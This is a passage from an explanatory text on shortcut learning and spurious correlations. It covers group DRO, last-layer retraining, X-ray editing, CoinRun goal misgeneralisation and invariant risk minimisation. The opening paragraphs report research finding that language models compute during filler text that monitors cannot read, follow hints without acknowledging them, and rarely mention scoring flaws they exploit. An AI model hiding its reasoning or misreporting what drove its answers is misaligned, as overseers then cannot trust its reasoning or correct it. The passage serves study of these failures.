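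*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that models can also compute while writing irrelevant text. With the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler before the answer, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one test and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. The filler contained nothing about the problems, so a monitor reading it could not have learned how the model solved them.

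Models also often wrote out the decoding when they did not need to. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, the rate of following a complex hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any model and type of hint, even where the model could have decoded the hint silently. This helps monitoring at present, but the behaviour is easier to train away than it would be if the models needed to write out the decoding.

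### Training models to mention cues

Ordinary training changes how often models mention cues. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages, on 100 questions with a simple hint.

| Training stage | Followed the hint | Did not acknowledge it, among those that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 19% | 43% |
| Preference training | 15% | 57% |
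| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 51% |

The figures in the last column are corrected for chance, and the last two do not differ significantly. After fine-tuning on examples, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that it conflicted with the hint, and openly chose the hinted answer instead. One text reads, "Given that the answer is B according to the metadata, I'll go with B". After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, it more often argued for the hinted answer as if the reasoning were its own. Later training made the model less likely to follow the hint but no more candid than after the first stage. These results come from one model family, so other training programmes might have different effects.

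Rewarding a model only for correct answers has not reliably led it to acknowledge the cues it used. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, such training increased acknowledgement only modestly before the gains levelled off. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit a flaw in how its answers were scored, its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

Developers can instead train models to say when they are exploiting such a flaw. Zaman and Srivastava describe a 2025 method for this, verbalisation fine-tuning by Turpin and colleagues, but consider it unclear how far the effect extends to other cues, because the test cases closely resembled the training cases.

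This training rewards a model for mentioning cues, so the model could learn to mention answer keys and professors wherever they appear while still leaving out a cue like formal writing. It could also learn to say that a hint affected its answer when it had not. A test for both problems would need to include kinds of cue that were absent from training, and questions where a cue is present but does not change the answer.

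## Training a model not to rely on a known cue

A model that has learned to mention a cue may still rely on it. If developers know which cue is the problem, they can change the training so that relying on the cue no longer lowers the loss. Several methods for this work well on standard tests, but all of them need information that ordinary training data doesn't include.

### Birds on the wrong background

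The usual test case is Waterbirds, the source of the earlier example of sorting waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of forests, lakes or the ocean. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have a matching background, which gives four groups:

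| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure accuracy in every group. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues calculate the average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training data.

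A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way classified every training image correctly and had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The smallest group is only 1.2% of the training set, so misclassifying 40% of its images lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% in two of the groups.

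The same thing happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

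Here *θ* is the network's weights and *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training examples in group *g*. The method is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It needs a group label for every training image, but not for images the model processes once deployed.

The training data in the earlier 80/95 example can be split into two groups, one where the cue matches the answer and one containing the exceptions. Under the new formula, any weight on the cue raises the loss among the exceptions, so the best rule gives the cue no weight and uses the core feature alone. That rule is right 80% of the time in both groups, so training accuracy falls from 95% to 80% when the model stops relying on the cue.

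In practice, the algorithm gives each group a priority *q*<sub>g</sub>, all equal at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's priority by *e*<sup>ηℓ</sup>, where *η* is a small step size, and rescale the priorities so that they add up to one.
3. Adjust the network to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's priority.

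If *η* is 0.01 and one group's loss stays 2 higher than another's for 100 updates of each, the first group's priority grows to about 7.4 (*e*<sup>2</sup>) times the second's. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

#### Why the network must not fit everything

A large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so minimising the maximum instead of the average makes little difference. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly. In one version they made the usual penalty on the sum of the squared weights 10,000 times stronger. In another they stopped training after a single pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy on Waterbirds.

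| Training settings | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Under standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 17 points on Waterbirds but not at all on CelebA, where it and ordinary training both scored 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues' statement that it brings no improvement under these settings therefore holds for CelebA but not for Waterbirds. The stronger penalty still helped much more. It also made ordinary training much worse, because a network that cannot fit all the training data must get some examples wrong, and errors in the smallest group raise the average loss least.

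Even with the penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding *C*/√*n*<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss. With *C* = 2, the value that worked best, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

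A simpler remedy is to draw examples from all groups equally often. After a wider search over settings, this reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. But on a language task, where the cue was words like "never", its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%).

### Retraining only the last layer

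Group DRO changes how the whole network is trained, but Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that retraining only the last layer can be enough.

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues first train a network in the ordinary way, without group labels, then discard the last layer and freeze the rest. From held-out data they take every example in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. They fit a new last layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty that favours dropping unneeded features. They do this for ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

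On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. These results are close to those of group DRO, although the method needs group labels only for the small held-out set.

A new last layer can only use features that the network already computes, so the ordinary network must have learned to recognise the birds even though its predictions relied partly on the water. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

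| Training images | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

With the background removed, the networks recognised birds almost equally well, even the one trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds. This does not prove that they learned to recognise birds from Waterbirds, because all of them had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds.

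Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks that had no earlier training, using stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit on top matched the answer in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network given a new last layer could classify the harder picture below nearly as well as a network trained on that picture alone. It could not do so when the digit always matched and the picture showed a car or a truck. Training can leave a core feature almost unlearned if the cue is much simpler and always matches the answer, but a few exceptions seem to be enough for the network to learn the feature.

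Reweighting also has limits when the features are present. ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture. On images where texture and shape conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with their textures removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### When the smallest group has eight images

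The Waterbirds results depend on having many exceptions for testing and tuning. In a real project, the held-out data would usually be as unbalanced as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports tests of five remedies under those conditions, though not on Waterbirds.

The experiments used nine versions of five image collections. Eight versions had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight training images and two validation images in each of the smallest groups. Their tasks included recognising smiles when a watermark indicated the answer and detecting breast cancer in tissue when the colour of the slide indicated the hospital. The ninth version consisted of photographs of ovarian follicles and had more images. Nobody had added or strengthened its cue, which was that more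 mature follicles tend to be larger.

Besides group DRO and last-layer retraining, Delzer and Bender tested three methods based on explanations. Two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first find the cue's direction in the network's internal activity, as TCAV does. P-ClArC then removes that direction from the activity, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its classification. A teacher then judges whether the altered picture belongs to the new class. If only the cue has changed, CFKD adds the picture to the training data with its original label.

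The table averages the results over all nine versions, using correct group labels for the methods that need them.

| Method | Mean accuracy of the four groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Every method helped on average, but none came near the 90% worst-group accuracy common on Waterbirds. The ranking of the methods is less certain. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to have the same data, so in eight of the nine tests last-layer retraining had to reuse 32 images from the original training set. The networks already classified nearly all of those images correctly, which left little loss for retraining to reduce. Kirichenko and colleagues had warned against reusing training data like this. On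 the follicles, with 93 images per group, last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods, 70.8%.

CFKD, which Bender had helped to develop, had the advantage of information that the other methods did not get, because the teacher that stood in for a human expert was a network trained on balanced data. CFKD did not help everywhere either. On one version of the cancer task, its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

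The shortage of validation images affected most of the methods. When a group has two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a search over many settings will find some that get both right by luck. In several cases, the settings that scored best on the validation images were far from the best on the test set. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier benchmark studies with mixed results. In some of these, ordinary training did as well as the specialised remedies or better.

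### Editing X-rays

Another approach is to change the data so that the cue stops predicting the answer, as Pomerleau did by painting false guardrails into ALVINN's training images. Image generators now make this possible for cues that are much harder to paint by hand.

*RoentMod* describes a program that follows written instructions to add signs of a disease to a real chest X-ray while keeping the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists examined 800 edited X-rays and found 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding was visible in 89% to 99% of the X-rays. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and small nodules, from the later experiments.

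They also used the program to look for shortcuts in which a model treats one disease as a cue for another. Very ill patients often have several conditions at once, so a model that learns many diagnoses together can raise its score by detecting general signs of illness. To test for this, they took films with no findings, added one disease and measured how the predictions for the others changed. Those predictions shifted in all the existing models they tested. In Ark+, the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised predictions by 20 to 58 percentiles.

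Some of that rise may be justified. For most other diseases, the radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the films edited to show the disease, so a model that reported one was sometimes right. These edits isolate a single feature less well than swapping a metal token does.

The researchers then trained a model on real NIH films and edited copies of them. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing public model trained only on real NIH films.

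| Finding | NIH, real films only | NIH, with edited films | PadChest, real films only | PadChest, with edited films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains were mostly smaller on the Spanish X-rays in PadChest, where lung masses became slightly harder to detect. Breaking the links between diseases may not explain all of the improvement. The generator had learned what diseases look like from another American collection, MIMIC-CXR, so the edited X-rays also contained information from that collection.

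The new model responded much less to unrelated diseases, but it had learned a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction and tended to underestimate one disease when another was present. Each edit had added only one disease, so in the edited films the presence of one disease was a sign that the others were absent. Anyone who edits a dataset to remove one correlation has to check which new ones the edits create.

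### The agent that ran past the coin

A classifier that relies on the background can give a wrong label. When a system chooses its own actions, a spurious correlation can also determine where those actions lead. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game.

The agent, a neural network that sees the screen and controls the character, starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a route. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

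Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Further tests suggested that it had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall. In training, a reward for reaching the end would have been identical to the reward for reaching the coin, so the score didn't favour either goal.

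Even after the coin has moved, the score can make an agent that just runs right look partly successful, because it will often hit the coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. *CoinRun* suggests that the difference came from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

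Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as though it had a different goal. A driving policy that waits for its own brake light fails to do anything useful, whereas the CoinRun agent remained competent at pursuing the goal it had learned from the correlation. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralisation as potentially the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can do more damage pursuing the wrong goal than an incapable one can by accident.

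The correlation need not be perfect, and the substitute goal can be a step towards the real one. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was always worthwhile. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

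#### Moving the coin

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, and more randomness reduced it further. The coin's position doesn't have to vary across the whole level. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins in any position.

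Surprisingly, 2% was enough here, even though 5% of exceptions left such a large gap on Waterbirds. Memorisation may be part of the reason. The 2023 repeat used 100,000 training levels, so 2% would be 2,000 levels, each with many moments to learn from. A network can memorise 56 birds much more easily than that many levels.

But the 2% figure does not hold generally. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agent still tended to go to the corner until the region was quite large.

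### Somebody has to suspect the cue

All of these remedies started from a person's judgement about what the model should ignore. Sagawa and colleagues divided the images by background because they had pasted the backgrounds in. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected its position was a cue.

A rough guess at the cue can be enough, as long as it includes a label closely related to the cue. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues pretended not to know that the cue was the person's sex. They formed 64 groups from hair colour and five other labels: whether the person wore lipstick, which is closely related to sex, and four irrelevant ones, such as whether the person wore glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

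Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to group heat maps. It worked reliably only on artificial images of squares, where the cue was background brightness. On the hair-colour task it sorted people by background colour instead of sex, and on one version of the cancer task it picked out slides with a black bar across them. The background colour and the black bar may have been real cues too. Even on the squares, the researchers had to mark the clusters by hand, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have got the same results.

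### Comparing several sources

If nobody can name the cue, data from several places may reveal it, because a spurious correlation often varies in strength between them. Suppose the core feature in the 80/95 example is right 80% of the time at two hospitals, while the cue is right 95% of the time at one and 85% at the other. The best weights are then:

| Data | Weight on the core feature | Weight on the cue |
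|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | log 19 ≈ 2.94 |
| Hospital B | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | log 5.67 ≈ 1.73 |
| Equal numbers from both, mixed | log 4 ≈ 1.39 | log 9 ≈ 2.20 |

Mixing the data from the two hospitals doesn't help, since the cue still outweighs the core feature. The cue's weight differs between the hospitals, which is useful evidence, but a developer loses it by not keeping track of which hospital each example came from.

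Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses this disagreement. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a classifier *w*, which turns them into an answer. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out, the same classifier must be the best possible one in every training environment *e*, where *R*<sup>e</sup> is the average loss:

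$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

In the two-hospital example, the best weight on the cue differs between the hospitals, so no classifier that uses the cue can meet this condition. The representation therefore has to leave the cue out.

Checking every possible classifier during training would be impractical. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that for linear classifiers it is enough to check a single scaling factor. The version used in practice, which *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) describes, therefore multiplies the model's output by a number *t* and penalises any slope in the loss at *t* = 1:

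$$\sum_e\left[R^e(f)+\alpha\left(\frac{d}{dt}R^e(t f)\Big|_{t=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The rule fitted to the mixed data would make predictions that are too cautious at hospital A and too confident at hospital B. Scaling its output up at A or down at B would lower the loss there, so the rule receives a penalty at both hospitals. A rule that uses only the core feature, with weight log 4, receives no penalty at either.

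The method fails if the cue is equally strong in all the sources. If the cue were right 95% of the time at both hospitals, a classifier using it would satisfy the condition perfectly. Chest drains could be such a cue, because doctors use them everywhere. The 2022 paper calls these features spurious invariant features and adds a step to filter them out. It also notes that the method assumes an invariant representation exists.

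A small penalty can be misleading too. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a rule that matches the best invariant rule on nearly all the training data and the ordinary rule everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because the penalty depends only on the training environments. In a new environment far enough from those, the constructed rule behaves almost entirely like the ordinary one and makes the same mistakes.

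*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a variant of invariant risk minimization for data without labelled sources. ZIN uses additional information about each example to divide the data into environments, so somebody still has to supply more than the inputs and answers.

A correction can also stop working when the model is used at a different hospital. Yang and colleagues studied this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), where the cues were signs of age, race and sex. Correcting for them narrowed the differences in error rates between groups of patients on data from the original source. The models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at other hospitals, so a hospital choosing between corrected models would need to test them on its own patients. Models that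 encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at the other hospitals.
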